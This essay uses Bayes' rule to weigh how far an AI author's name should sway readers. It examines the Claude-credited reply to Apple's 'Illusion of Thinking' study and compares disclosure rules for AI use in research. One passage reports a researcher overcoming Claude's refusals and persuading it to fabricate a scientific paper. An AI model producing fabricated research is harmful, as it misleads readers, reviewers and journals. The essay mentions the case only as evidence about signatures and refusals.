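Until someone runs that test, nobody can say how much an AI's name sways readers of research. We can still work out how much it should sway them and look closely at one example. In June 2025, a short reply to a study by Apple appeared on arXiv with an AI system as its first author. One of its main arguments was right and another was badly wrong, and people shared both widely.

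### How much a name should count

A reader who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false gives it odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how far to move after seeing a name:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the name, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier the name is to appear on a true claim than on a false one:

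likelihood ratio = P(name appears, if the claim is true) ÷ P(name appears, if the claim is false)

Suppose an AI's name appears on 60 percent of the true claims in some field and 50 percent of the false ones. The ratio is 1.2, so a reader who starts at even odds should be about 55 percent confident in a claim after seeing the name on it. If the reader treats the ratio as 3, they will be 75 percent confident. Borrowed authority is the difference between the reader's confidence and the confidence the name justifies, which is about 20 percentage points here.

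The same misjudgment of the ratio has the largest effect on readers who are unsure:

| Belief before seeing the name | Belief a ratio of 1.2 supports | Belief of a reader who uses 3 | Borrowed authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 13 points |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 5 points |

The reader's starting belief should take into account everything else they know, so someone who has already found a mistake in the argument starts out less confident in the claim. The name is evidence about whether the claim is true, but it cannot improve the argument. A reader who has become more confident of the conclusion may easily overrate the argument.

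### When a signature is informative

A scientist's name on a paper is evidence for its claims largely because there are claims the scientist would refuse to sign. An LLM that writes whatever its users request doesn't refuse any. Suppose Ruiz asks an LLM to argue that her nitrate sensor is accurate, a competitor asks the same LLM to argue that it isn't, and both list the LLM as an author. One paper must be wrong, but the LLM's name is on both, so the name doesn't help readers tell which.

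Current systems refuse some requests. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes how a University of Virginia researcher got a few refusals from Claude Opus 4.6 before persuading it to fabricate a paper. Such refusals might raise the ratio a little above 1, because people with false claims have to try harder.

A capable system's name may deserve more weight. The likelihood ratio also equals the odds that a claim credited to the system is true, divided by the odds for comparable claims in general. If half of a field's claims are true but three quarters of those credited to one system are, the ratio is 3, and a reader who uses 3 gives the system only the credit it has earned. Now that Claude has found the 3SUM algorithm, its name on a mathematical claim is probably stronger evidence that the claim is true than it was in 2025.

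When an AI is credited as an author, it is hard to know whose track record its name represents. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation. The work took more than 110 drafts and two weeks, instead of the usual year. The physicist found Claude impressively capable, but sloppy enough that it took an expert to judge its accuracy. This success is stronger evidence of what Claude can do with this physicist than with someone who can't spot its mistakes, but the same name would appear on the paper in both cases.

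A reader who knows that a claim has passed a sound check has little need of the AI's name. Suppose a check passes 99 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50 to 99 percent. If the reader also overestimates the AI's name as evidence, giving it a likelihood ratio of 3, their confidence rises only to 99.7 percent. Without the check, the same overestimate would have raised it from 50 to 75 percent. For the same reason, an AI's name can add little unearned confidence that a theorem is true once a computer has checked the proof.

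### The Apple paper

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could gradually make harder, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. The argument that followed focused on two of the puzzles.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for the smallest puzzles and three for the rest.

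Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Close to that size, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The team concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise. Many readers went further, including one quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* who announced that Apple had proved such models "don't actually reason at all".

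### What the reply got right

The reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), first appeared under the names "C. Opus, Anthropic" and "A. Lawsen, Open Philanthropy". C. Opus was the model Claude Opus 4. Alex Lawsen worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, an American funding organisation.

Its best argument concerned River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Apple had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. Apple's revised paper drops them. It explains that the need for a larger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure", which concedes only indirectly that the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues add, fairly, that most of their models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

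The reply also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, later found good evidence for this. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had great trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to succeed. Apple had tested other models, so these results don't show that those models could have done the same.

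### What the reply got wrong

The reply explained the Tower of Hanoi failures by a limit on output. LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Apple had allowed most of its models up to 64,000 of them. The first version assumed that a model had to write out its whole list of moves again at every step. At 10 tokens per move, the total for N disks is then roughly

5 × (2ᴺ)²

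The first version calculated from this that the models would run out of tokens at 7 or 8 disks, almost exactly where Apple had found the collapse. But the formula gives 20,480 tokens for 6 disks and 81,920 for 7, so a model with a limit of 64,000 should solve puzzles of at most 6 disks. In Apple's tests, however, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with that limit, solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2 percent of its attempts. The arithmetic error made a false assumption appear to fit the data.

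Models list their moves only once. For 8 disks that takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the output limit, and the limit becomes an obstacle only at 13 disks. It therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles, and Apple has removed those above 12 disks, but it cannot explain the collapse at 8 disks.

The second version corrects the calculation and admits that the collapse comes well before the limit. It then proposes that the models chose to stop early, and says its "high-level conclusion remains unchanged". The main evidence for this choice is one post on X showing a model that said it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on the 8-disk puzzle, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would explain missing moves, but not why a model made a wrong one.

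Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of the required output explained the failures. They asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached, so it never had to produce a long list. It still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks.

The reply's own experiment had several models write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The reply reports "very high accuracy" without giving the number of trials, and states in a footnote that the budget was too small for a proper sample. Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, objects that programs for this famous puzzle are widely available online, so the models may have memorised one. Even if they hadn't, writing a correct program is a different skill from carrying out 255 steps without error, which is the skill Apple had tested.

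The reference to Apple's paper also gives the wrong identifier, which belongs to the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. A reader could have found this mistake in seconds, and the second version repeats it.

### Who contributed what

A note in the second version says that Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed the impossible River Crossing puzzles. Claude did most of the writing. According to a footnote, Claude's draft had counted the tokens for the Tower of Hanoi the simpler way, with the list of moves written once, and a human reader of the draft suggested the wrong assumption.

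On this account, people came up with both the best argument and the worst one. A reader who trusted the paper because of Claude would have credited Claude with Lawsen's discovery, and a reader who blamed Claude for the bad formula would also have been wrong. The byline listed both contributors but didn't show where either argument came from.

### How the paper spread

The first reports relied on different names. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) presented a detailed rebuttal by Lawsen, "a researcher at Open Philanthropy", then mentioned that the paper credited Claude as coauthor. Fudzilla (2025) attributed the criticism to "a top boffin". VentureBeat treated the reasoning model's coauthorship as important. It also said that asking for programs had "eliminated the collapse entirely", although the paper called its results preliminary.

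Other readers could not tell who C. Opus was. *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) suggested that the name "may refer to Claude Opus". *Anthropic fires back*, in the telecoms trade outlet RCR Wireless, took Anthropic to be the lead author. A correction now explains that the first author was an AI system. The outlet kept the headline, with an asterisk after "Anthropic", and the article still describes "Anthropic's beef" with Apple.

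lak3shore, in *short-essay on illusions*, wrote that Anthropic had published the rebuttal, and a forum post, *Is AI Just an "Illusion of Thinking"?*, announced that Anthropic had proved Apple wrong. AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* credited "the makers of Claude" and remarked that it would be even more impressive if Claude had written the response itself. Claude had, for the most part. It was the makers who hadn't.

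Readers can easily mistake an AI system's affiliation for its developer's endorsement. "C. Opus, Anthropic" looks like an initial, a surname and an employer. When an employee signs a paper about their company's product, colleagues have often read it first, so readers are partly right to assume the company supports it. For an AI system, the affiliation only identifies the developer, and anyone with a Claude account could have produced a paper with that affiliation.

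Readers who confuse the system with its maker also misjudge which doubts apply. Anthropic's engineers would know a great deal about how Claude handles long outputs, so a reply from them would deserve some extra weight on that subject. They would also have an interest in defending Claude, which was among the models Apple had criticised. Some readers who thought the company had written the paper credited it with expertise that nobody at Anthropic had contributed, while others wrongly discounted it as corporate self-defence.

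### The joke and the second version

According to The Decoder, Lawsen later told readers that the rebuttal was a joke full of errors, and that watching it go viral was "kind of scary". A comment under Sukhareva's post quotes him saying on X that he had expected the first author's name, which was an AI's, to make the joke fairly clear.

In *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Kellogg quotes Lawsen's essay on the affair. Lawsen writes that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, so his "obvious satire" looked to them like ordinary work. If that is right, most readers could not have told from the text alone that it was a joke.

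The second version corrects the token calculation, answers critics and defends the conclusion. It lists Lawsen as the only author. He explains that he thought Claude had done enough to be first author, but arXiv's policy did not allow it. In the acknowledgments he thanks Claude for "doing the bulk of the writing and deserving most of the credit". The change of byline therefore made a person responsible for the paper without hiding Claude's part.

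In June 2026, after the correction, a listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, still showed the first abstract under the title *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*. That abstract says the experiments "systematically exceed" the output limits at the points of failure, while the second version says only that they "risk" exceeding them. A one-line summary above the abstract stated the original claim as fact.

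Other papers also took the reply seriously. Within days, V. Dantas and "G. Pro", presumably Google's Gemini Pro, published another paper. In the abstract, reproduced in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), they call the critique by Opus and Lawsen "compelling" but add that its conclusions may be too simple. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, writing that September, describe Lawsen as leading the defence of reasoning models. They don't mention that he had called the reply a joke, or that an AI had written most of it.

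### Three possible sources of its authority

Part of the paper's influence may have come from Claude's name. An AI answering a study's claim that AI systems can't reason makes a good story, and some readers may have thought an AI would be well placed to explain why AI systems fail. But people also share good stories they don't believe, so the sharing alone is weak evidence of trust.

Anthropic's name may also have lent the arguments authority. The writers who credited the company evidently thought its name was worth putting in a headline. RCR Wireless rightly noted in its correction that the arguments were the same whoever had made them, but readers who had not checked the arguments had lost their main reason to believe them.

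Many people also wanted an answer to Apple's study. The title of *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, shows how damaging some people thought the study was. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus accuses AI enthusiasts of seizing on the reply to save face. Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, is not neutral, but VentureBeat's account partly supports him. An anonymous user on X had already raised the objection about output limits, and other critics had raised others. The reply gathered such objections into a document that looked like a paper and that people could cite.

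We can't tell from one case how much each influence contributed. Suppose a reader moved from even odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Claude's name might have tripled the odds and Anthropic's doubled them. The reader would reach the same belief if Claude's name had no effect, Anthropic's doubled the odds, and the wish for a rebuttal tripled them. Most readers met all these influences at once, along with Lawsen's name, the arXiv page and a funny title, and nobody recorded what they believed beforehand.

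Comparisons with other texts don't isolate the effect of the AI byline. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, made a similar objection later that month. All three work at Pfizer, and no AI is on the byline. But their comment came after the first wave of interest and had a much drier title, so any difference in attention could have several causes. The second version of the reply has no AI byline either, but its arguments had changed and the joke was already public. Selection also makes the case unusual, because people only study a reply like this one if it spreads.

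### Rejecting a good argument

Readers can also believe a claim too little because an AI is credited with it. In the earlier example, the name justified a belief of about 55 percent. A reader who starts at even odds and treats the name as evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of one third, ends at 25 percent, about 30 points too low. AI labels lower trust slightly on average, so this error may well be more common than believing a claim too much because of the name.

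Marcus called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and cited Sukhareva's verdict that the "LLM-generated debunking is weak at best". He did not mention the impossible River Crossing puzzles, which Sukhareva called the Apple paper's biggest weakness. Marcus had reasons unrelated to AI for dismissing the reply, because the errors were real and Lawsen had admitted to joking. But anyone who relied on his summary would have rejected the correct objection about River Crossing along with a bad one.

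The second version's footnote says that most commenters insisted the paper's mistakes must be hallucinations, when a person had made the best-known one. In *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours*, a thread on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, users argued over a security flaw credited to the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had used Claude. One responded that they would have to find an operating system that "isn't slop friendly". But people can test a security flaw, and whether the attack works doesn't depend on who found it.

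Readers could have tested the River Crossing argument too. Six pairs make twelve people, and each person and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹² × 2 = 8,192 arrangements. A short program can try every legal crossing between them and confirm that no route gets everyone across.

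## Disclosure rules that tell readers what was checked

Most claims in research papers are harder to test than the River Crossing puzzle, so readers usually depend on the authors to have checked what an AI produced. An AI statement is the natural place to report those checks, but many papers have none, and most statements cover little beyond which tool was used and for what task.

### How often authors disclose

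In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) went through every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, over five days in September 2026. Of the 152 papers, 55.9 percent had no AI statement and 34.9 percent reported using AI for the mathematics. Another 5.3 percent reported only other uses, such as language editing, and 3.9 percent stated that the authors had used no AI. De Bie emailed the authors, asking for a statement or commenting on the one they had written. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers.

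Some authors who included no statement may not have used AI, so the survey cannot show how many concealed its use. De Bie suspects that more than a third of the papers used AI for the mathematics. He looked at only two fields in one week, and other parts of mathematics may differ.

Disclosure rates are far lower at medical journals. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, studied 82,829 manuscripts that 13 JAMA Network journals received between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2.7 percent of them, though the monthly figure rose from 1.6 to 4.2 percent over the period. In April 2024, BMJ Group began requiring authors to say whether they had used AI. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors disclosed AI use for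 5.7 percent of the 25,114 research papers submitted between then and November 2024. In surveys cited in the same paper, 50 to 76 percent of researchers said they used AI in their work.

Disclosure rates are similarly low in published medical articles. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports disclosure statements in 2.5 percent of 2,046 empirical articles, and *Lexical Diffusion* reports disclosed AI writing help in 4.4 percent of 633 articles from an ophthalmology journal.

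*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how many disclosures are missing. A commercial detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open* as containing AI-generated text, and only six of those 195 (3.1 percent) included a disclosure that an LLM was used for the writing. The detector is unreliable, since it also flagged a few articles from before ChatGPT and missed nine of the 15 that disclosed LLM use. But even if half of the 195 were false alarms, only about 6 percent of the rest would have included a disclosure.

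Disclosure rates also depend on where a journal asks for the statement. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that a Peking University study found disclosures in only 76 of some 75,000 papers, or 0.1 percent. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports a rate of 3.7 percent for engineering articles in 2025. Most of those disclosures seem to come from Elsevier journals, which ask for a separate declaration. The Peking team worked mainly from open-access copies, so it probably missed many Elsevier articles.

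Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40 percent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. However, 95 of the ICLR papers, which shared no authors, contained the same three-paragraph statement word for word, and a detector flagged it as AI-generated. Those 95 teams are unlikely to have all used AI in exactly the same way.

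### When disclosure pays

An author who considers only self-interest will disclose AI use when

D < p × C

Here D is what the author expects to lose by disclosing the AI use, p is the chance that someone discovers it if the author hides it, and C is what the author would lose if it were discovered.

Suppose an LLM drafted the discussion section of Ruiz's river paper. She thinks she would lose one month of work by disclosing this, because a suspicious reviewer might delay the paper. If she didn't disclose it and was caught, she would lose 20 months, but she puts the chance of being caught at 2 percent. The other rows of the table change one number at a time. All the numbers are invented.

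| Situation | D | p | C | p × C | Cheaper for Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 month | 2% | 20 months | 0.4 months | Hiding |
| Harsher punishment | 1 month | 2% | 40 months | 0.8 months | Hiding |
| More effective checks | 1 month | 10% | 20 months | 2 months | Disclosing |
| Less stigma | 0.25 months | 2% | 20 months | 0.4 months | Disclosing |

Doubling the punishment does not change Ruiz's choice, because the journal hardly ever catches anyone. Experiments usually find that readers lose only a little trust when they learn AI was used, but Ruiz will act on the loss she expects, which may be larger.

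The inequality also suggests which uses authors will admit. Proofreading carries little stigma, so authors risk almost nothing by disclosing it, but they could lose a good deal by admitting that an LLM wrote the text. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a small sample that fits this prediction. About 80 percent of the disclosures were for proofreading and editing and about 3.5 percent for generating text, a more lopsided split than in surveys of how researchers use LLMs. At ICLR, 96.5 percent of the statements mentioned editing the paper, which is among the uses that matter least to readers and which many journals exempt from disclosure.

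Many people disclose without making this calculation, because they think they should. Others leave things out because they have forgotten them, and neither punishment nor tolerance will make their statements accurate. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, describe an experiment in which people who had written with an AI's help often misremembered, a week later, whether an idea or sentence had been theirs or the AI's.

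### From one line to a full methods section

A statement that protects readers from borrowed authority should do well on four questions:

1. Can readers learn from it what the AI did?
2. Can they learn who checked which claims, and how?
3. Can they learn what nobody has checked?
4. Does it keep the names of AI products away from the title, author line and abstract, where readers look for authority?

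A one-line statement such as "We used AI to prepare this manuscript" fails the first three. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, one editor complained that a statement is hard to interpret if it doesn't give the purpose of the AI use. Huiberts's *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* quotes a better template from STOC 2027, a conference on the theory of computing. Authors name the tool, its task and the sections it "materially affected", then state that they verified "all content, including references". Because that assurance covers everything equally, readers can't tell which lemmas somebody proved again and which somebody only skimmed.

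Percentage scales, like the one at Agents4Science, measure how much of the work the AI did but not whether anybody checked it. They can also hide how important the AI's part was, since an AI that contributed 5 percent of a paper might have supplied its central claim.

Xexéo proposed replacing the single scale with several, which he calls facets. An author can give a whole document, a section or a single paragraph its own code.

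| Facet | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Form: changes to an existing text | F0, none | F4, restructuring of the whole |
| Generation: how the text came about | G0, a person wrote it | G5, a designed process with many steps |
| Evaluation: how somebody reviewed it | E0, no review | E4, several stages or independent validation |
| Intent: why the author used AI | I0, no AI or no stated reason | I4, help with concepts or the argument |
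| Control: who directed the work | C0, a person | C4, a largely automatic process |
| Traceability: what records exist | T0, none | T4, records that outsiders can verify |

The first three facets form the basic version, and the other three are for papers that need more detail. Xexéo codes his own article F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. The codes mean that an AI generated the text through a long conversation that he guided, that the AI also helped with the concepts, and that a person reviewed everything. A one-line statement would leave out the help with concepts, which is probably what readers of a conceptual paper most want to know about.

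The weakness is in the Evaluation facet. Level E3 means that a person reviewed the entire passage, so an author who read it carefully and one who recalculated every figure could both choose E3. Level E4 covers both independent checking of claims and documented editorial stages, which might concern only the prose. Xexéo acknowledges that more levels mean more work for authors and that the codes may look more precise than they are.

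In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences should make detailed disclosure mandatory. He bases his case partly on reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission's authors admitted that they had never read it. SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer says its rule was vague, few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful, and violators were rarely disciplined.

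Kretschmer's essay has an AI statement at the top. He says he used GPT-5.6 Sol "for fact sourcing and checking" and lists four tasks, including searching for legal precedents and assembling the bibliography. He adds that a human did all the writing. The statement is clear about what the AI did, but a reader can't tell whether Kretschmer looked up the precedents himself afterwards. It also puts the product's name before the first argument. That does little harm in an essay about AI disclosure, but a journal that copied the layout would print "GPT" just below the author line of every paper that disclosed using it.

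Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, thinks that even a good disclosure only distributes credit. She wants a full methods section, perhaps a page long, because authors who use LLMs have adopted a new method and other sciences expect authors to describe their methods. She would like to know, for example, how often each LLM produced the key idea, what hints the authors gave it and which steps it left out. Only the people who ran the LLM can answer some of these questions. Once a proof is online, nobody else can find out whether the LLM would have discovered it unaided, because it may find the published proof.

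### Graded warnings and graded duties

Other proposals would increase disclosure where the risk is higher. Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang ran the Chinese experiment in which an AI label made false posts more credible. In *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), they suggest adding a notice that nobody has independently verified the content, with stronger warnings for medical claims than for news about technology. Such a notice would answer the third question, which most designs don't address, but only in general terms. Because it would apply to almost every preprint, readers might soon stop noticing it.

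In *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Aldawsari (2026) also proposes that disclosure in research papers be proportional to risk, because a yes-or-no statement treats language help the same as help with interpreting data. Mohapatra and Pruthi based their version on a survey of 109 computer scientists, who rated how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average was 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, 2.96 for writing or editing code and 2.46 for finding literature. They would make disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional below that.

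The same survey shows a problem with sorting by task alone. Respondents thought disclosure about half a point more necessary when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision. But under the proposed tiers, disclosing AI-written code is only recommended, even if nobody has tested the code.

Mohapatra and Pruthi's template for the statement partly fixes this. Authors use it to list what they used AI for and which of the mandatory tasks they did without it. They also explain how they reviewed the AI's work, for instance by saying that two of them tested the code, and take responsibility for the result. In the survey, 71 percent of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility explicitly, but authors did so in only 23 percent of the ICLR statements and 2 percent of the EMNLP ones.

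The researchers' own AI statement shows how hard it is to be complete. They disclosed using Claude Code for part of the software and checking the code by hand, but left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that found and classified the 13,867 disclosure statements in their study. They concealed nothing, since they fully described Gemini's role in the methods section and compared its output with human judgments there. But a reader who looked only at the AI statement would miss the AI's largest contribution.

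### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for each mathematics paper to include a section on tools and computing resources, covering proof assistants and other software as well as LLMs. Human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of the results. The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025. A smaller group published it the following June, and by August about 3,000 people had signed it, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026).

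The declaration doesn't prescribe a format. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of its authors, told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text, so agreeing on a template might have been too much to expect. The declaration encourages formal proofs where feasible, which would let a program do some of the checking.

The declaration's most useful rule for readers concerns attribution. LLMs often reproduce ideas without citing their source, so mathematicians should try to find the source and state in the paper if they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily. Authors who follow this rule report a specific gap in their own work. The same rule could apply to a lemma nobody had checked or an explanation nobody had tested, but the declaration doesn't cover those cases.

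| Design | What the AI did | Who checked which claims, and how | What nobody checked | Product names away from title, byline and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line statement | Vague | No | No | Usually |
| Percentage scale | Only the amount | No | No | Yes |
| Xexéo's facets | Yes | Only how much a person reviewed | Only roughly | Yes, in a separate field |
| Kretschmer's own statement | Yes | No | No | No |
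| Lin and Zhang's warning | No detail | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi's template | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leiden Declaration | Yes, in a form the authors choose | Only through formal proofs | Missing attributions | Left open |

### Whether to name the model

De Bie wants authors to state which models they used, for which section, theorem or lemma, and whether they used them to explore, prove or review. He compares the statement to a methodology section. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, a free add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX, makes part of this easier by linking each disclosure to a numbered theorem or lemma.

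Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues for naming the model so that others can try to reproduce its results. He wants researchers to publish the exact version, the prompts and any software that guided the model, along with a formal proof. An LLM may give a different answer each time, but others can repeat the run several times and compare the results, as chemists do with experiments that involve chance. Boldt also fears that prompting could become a secret art. He praises OpenAI for publishing the whole two-page prompt behind its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, but regrets that it did not reveal the model's version.

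In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that authors describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, "rather than advertise a particular product". Exact details of the system could go in a separate record when technically necessary. Guo sees AI companies' announcements as partly business communication, and an AI statement that names a product could serve the same purpose. Some authors told De Bie that they refuse to name the model they used. Fewer than half of the researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey wanted authors to name the model, which the JAMA Network requires.

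The two sides have different readers in mind. Someone trying to repeat the work needs the exact version, as does someone who later learns that one version made a particular kind of mistake. A reader skimming the first page has much less use for the name and is more likely to take it as a credential or mistake it for the developer's endorsement, as happened with "C. Opus, Anthropic". A public record linked from the methods section would give the exact version to readers who need it without putting the name in front of those who only skim the first page.

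Guo's condition, that the record is kept when technically necessary, is too weak, because authors can rarely know in advance which details somebody will need. A system's name can also be evidence on a subject where the system has a good track record, so moving the name will leave a few readers slightly less well informed. De Bie wants authors always to disclose money or early access from an AI company, which requires naming the company. That disclosure belongs in the conflict-of-interest statement, where readers expect to find reasons for doubt.

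### One paper under three designs

Suppose the river paper first appears with the author line "Ruiz, Berg and Claude". Claude wrote the code that analysed 300 sensor readings, and Berg recalculated a random 30 of them by hand and got matching results. Claude also drafted the discussion, where it suggested that the sensor reads too high in summer because warm water affects its coating. Ruiz read the whole discussion and looked up every reference, but neither she nor Berg tested the warm-water explanation.

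The table shows the paper's disclosure as a one-line statement, as Xexéo's facets, and as a report of checks. The report of checks combines Mohapatra and Pruthi's template, Guo's separate record, and a broader version of the declaration's rule on missing attributions.

| Design | Author line | AI statement | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Ruiz and Berg | "We used Claude to help prepare this paper." | Claude did something, which could be anything from correcting commas to supplying the explanation |
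| Facets, shown for the discussion | Ruiz and Berg | "Discussion: F0, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2" | An AI generated the discussion in a guided conversation and helped with the ideas; a person reviewed all of it; some prompts are available |
| Report of checks | Ruiz and Berg (guarantor) | "An LLM wrote the analysis code. Berg recalculated 30 of the 300 readings, chosen at random, and found no errors. An LLM also drafted the discussion and proposed the warm-water explanation, which we have not tested. Ruiz looked up every reference. The model, version and prompts are in the data archive." | The measurements have passed a limited check, the explanation is a guess, and Berg answers for the whole paper |

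Every part of the facet code is true, including E3, because Ruiz did review the whole discussion. But a reader could easily take E3 to mean that someone had tested the explanation. The report of checks doesn't give that impression, and it would be just as informative if Berg had thought of the explanation himself.

Because the report gives numbers, readers can also judge how good Berg's check was. If the code had got 30 of the 300 readings wrong, a random sample of 30 would have missed all the errors only about 4 percent of the time. If it had got just three wrong, the sample would have missed them about 73 percent of the time. Berg's check therefore makes a common fault unlikely but could easily have missed a rare one. The statement "The authors verified all content" would have sounded stronger, but readers couldn't have used it to calculate these odds.

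All three designs remove Claude from the author line, so its name won't appear in other papers' reference lists. The statement won't appear there either. If the warm-water explanation were one of the paper's main claims, Ruiz and Berg should also say in the abstract that they haven't tested it, because indexes often copy abstracts.

### What researchers have tested

Ahmetoglu and her colleagues tested whether their form, DAISY, helps authors write better disclosure statements. It asks authors how they used AI at each stage of the research and generates a statement from the answers. In a study with 31 authors, the DAISY statements were on average 127 characters longer than those the authors wrote unaided, and they met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors felt no less comfortable with the DAISY statements and preferred being able to edit them. The study measured what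 authors wrote, so it cannot show whether the statements were true or what readers would learn from them.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how the level of detail in AI disclosures affected 40 news readers. The articles carried no disclosure, a single line such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", or a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, stated that human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only when readers saw the paragraph. Readers could also spend tokens, which they believed were limited, to see an article's source. They checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, and most often after the paragraph.

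For a news outlet that wants subscribers, the paragraph was a failure. For research, the extra checking may matter more than the lost trust, especially if readers had trusted the text too much. But Prajod and colleagues did not vary whether the articles were accurate, so they can't show whether readers became better at telling good articles from bad ones. Their paragraph also gave only a general assurance of review, which a journalist could have signed after confirming two figures or all of them.

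*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) warns that readers may see a disclosure block and assume the outlet is being open without reading it. If readers of papers do the same, a long AI statement could itself give a paper authority it hasn't earned. The 95 identical ICLR statements would have reassured such readers as much as an honest one.

The remaining benefits are supported only by argument. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers judge a paper more accurately when the authors list what they did not check, or when the model's name moves to a separate record. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that their proposals need further research. The proposed experiment with a sound and a flawed version of the same paper could test all of these benefits if the researchers varied the AI statement as well as the byline.

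### Burden, stigma and false statements

A complete history of AI use may be impossible to write. An audience member at the editors' panel had consulted several AI models in about 100 interactions and could no longer reconstruct them all, although those interactions had helped to formulate the research's own models. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* points out that current rules assume authors can recognise what an AI contributed, which may not always be true. A report of checks requires less reconstruction. Ruiz may have forgotten which of 100 prompts produced the warm-water explanation, but she can go through the finished paper claim by claim and ask what she did to check each one. Huiberts's methods section would be more work, and it makes most sense for papers in which an AI found the main result.

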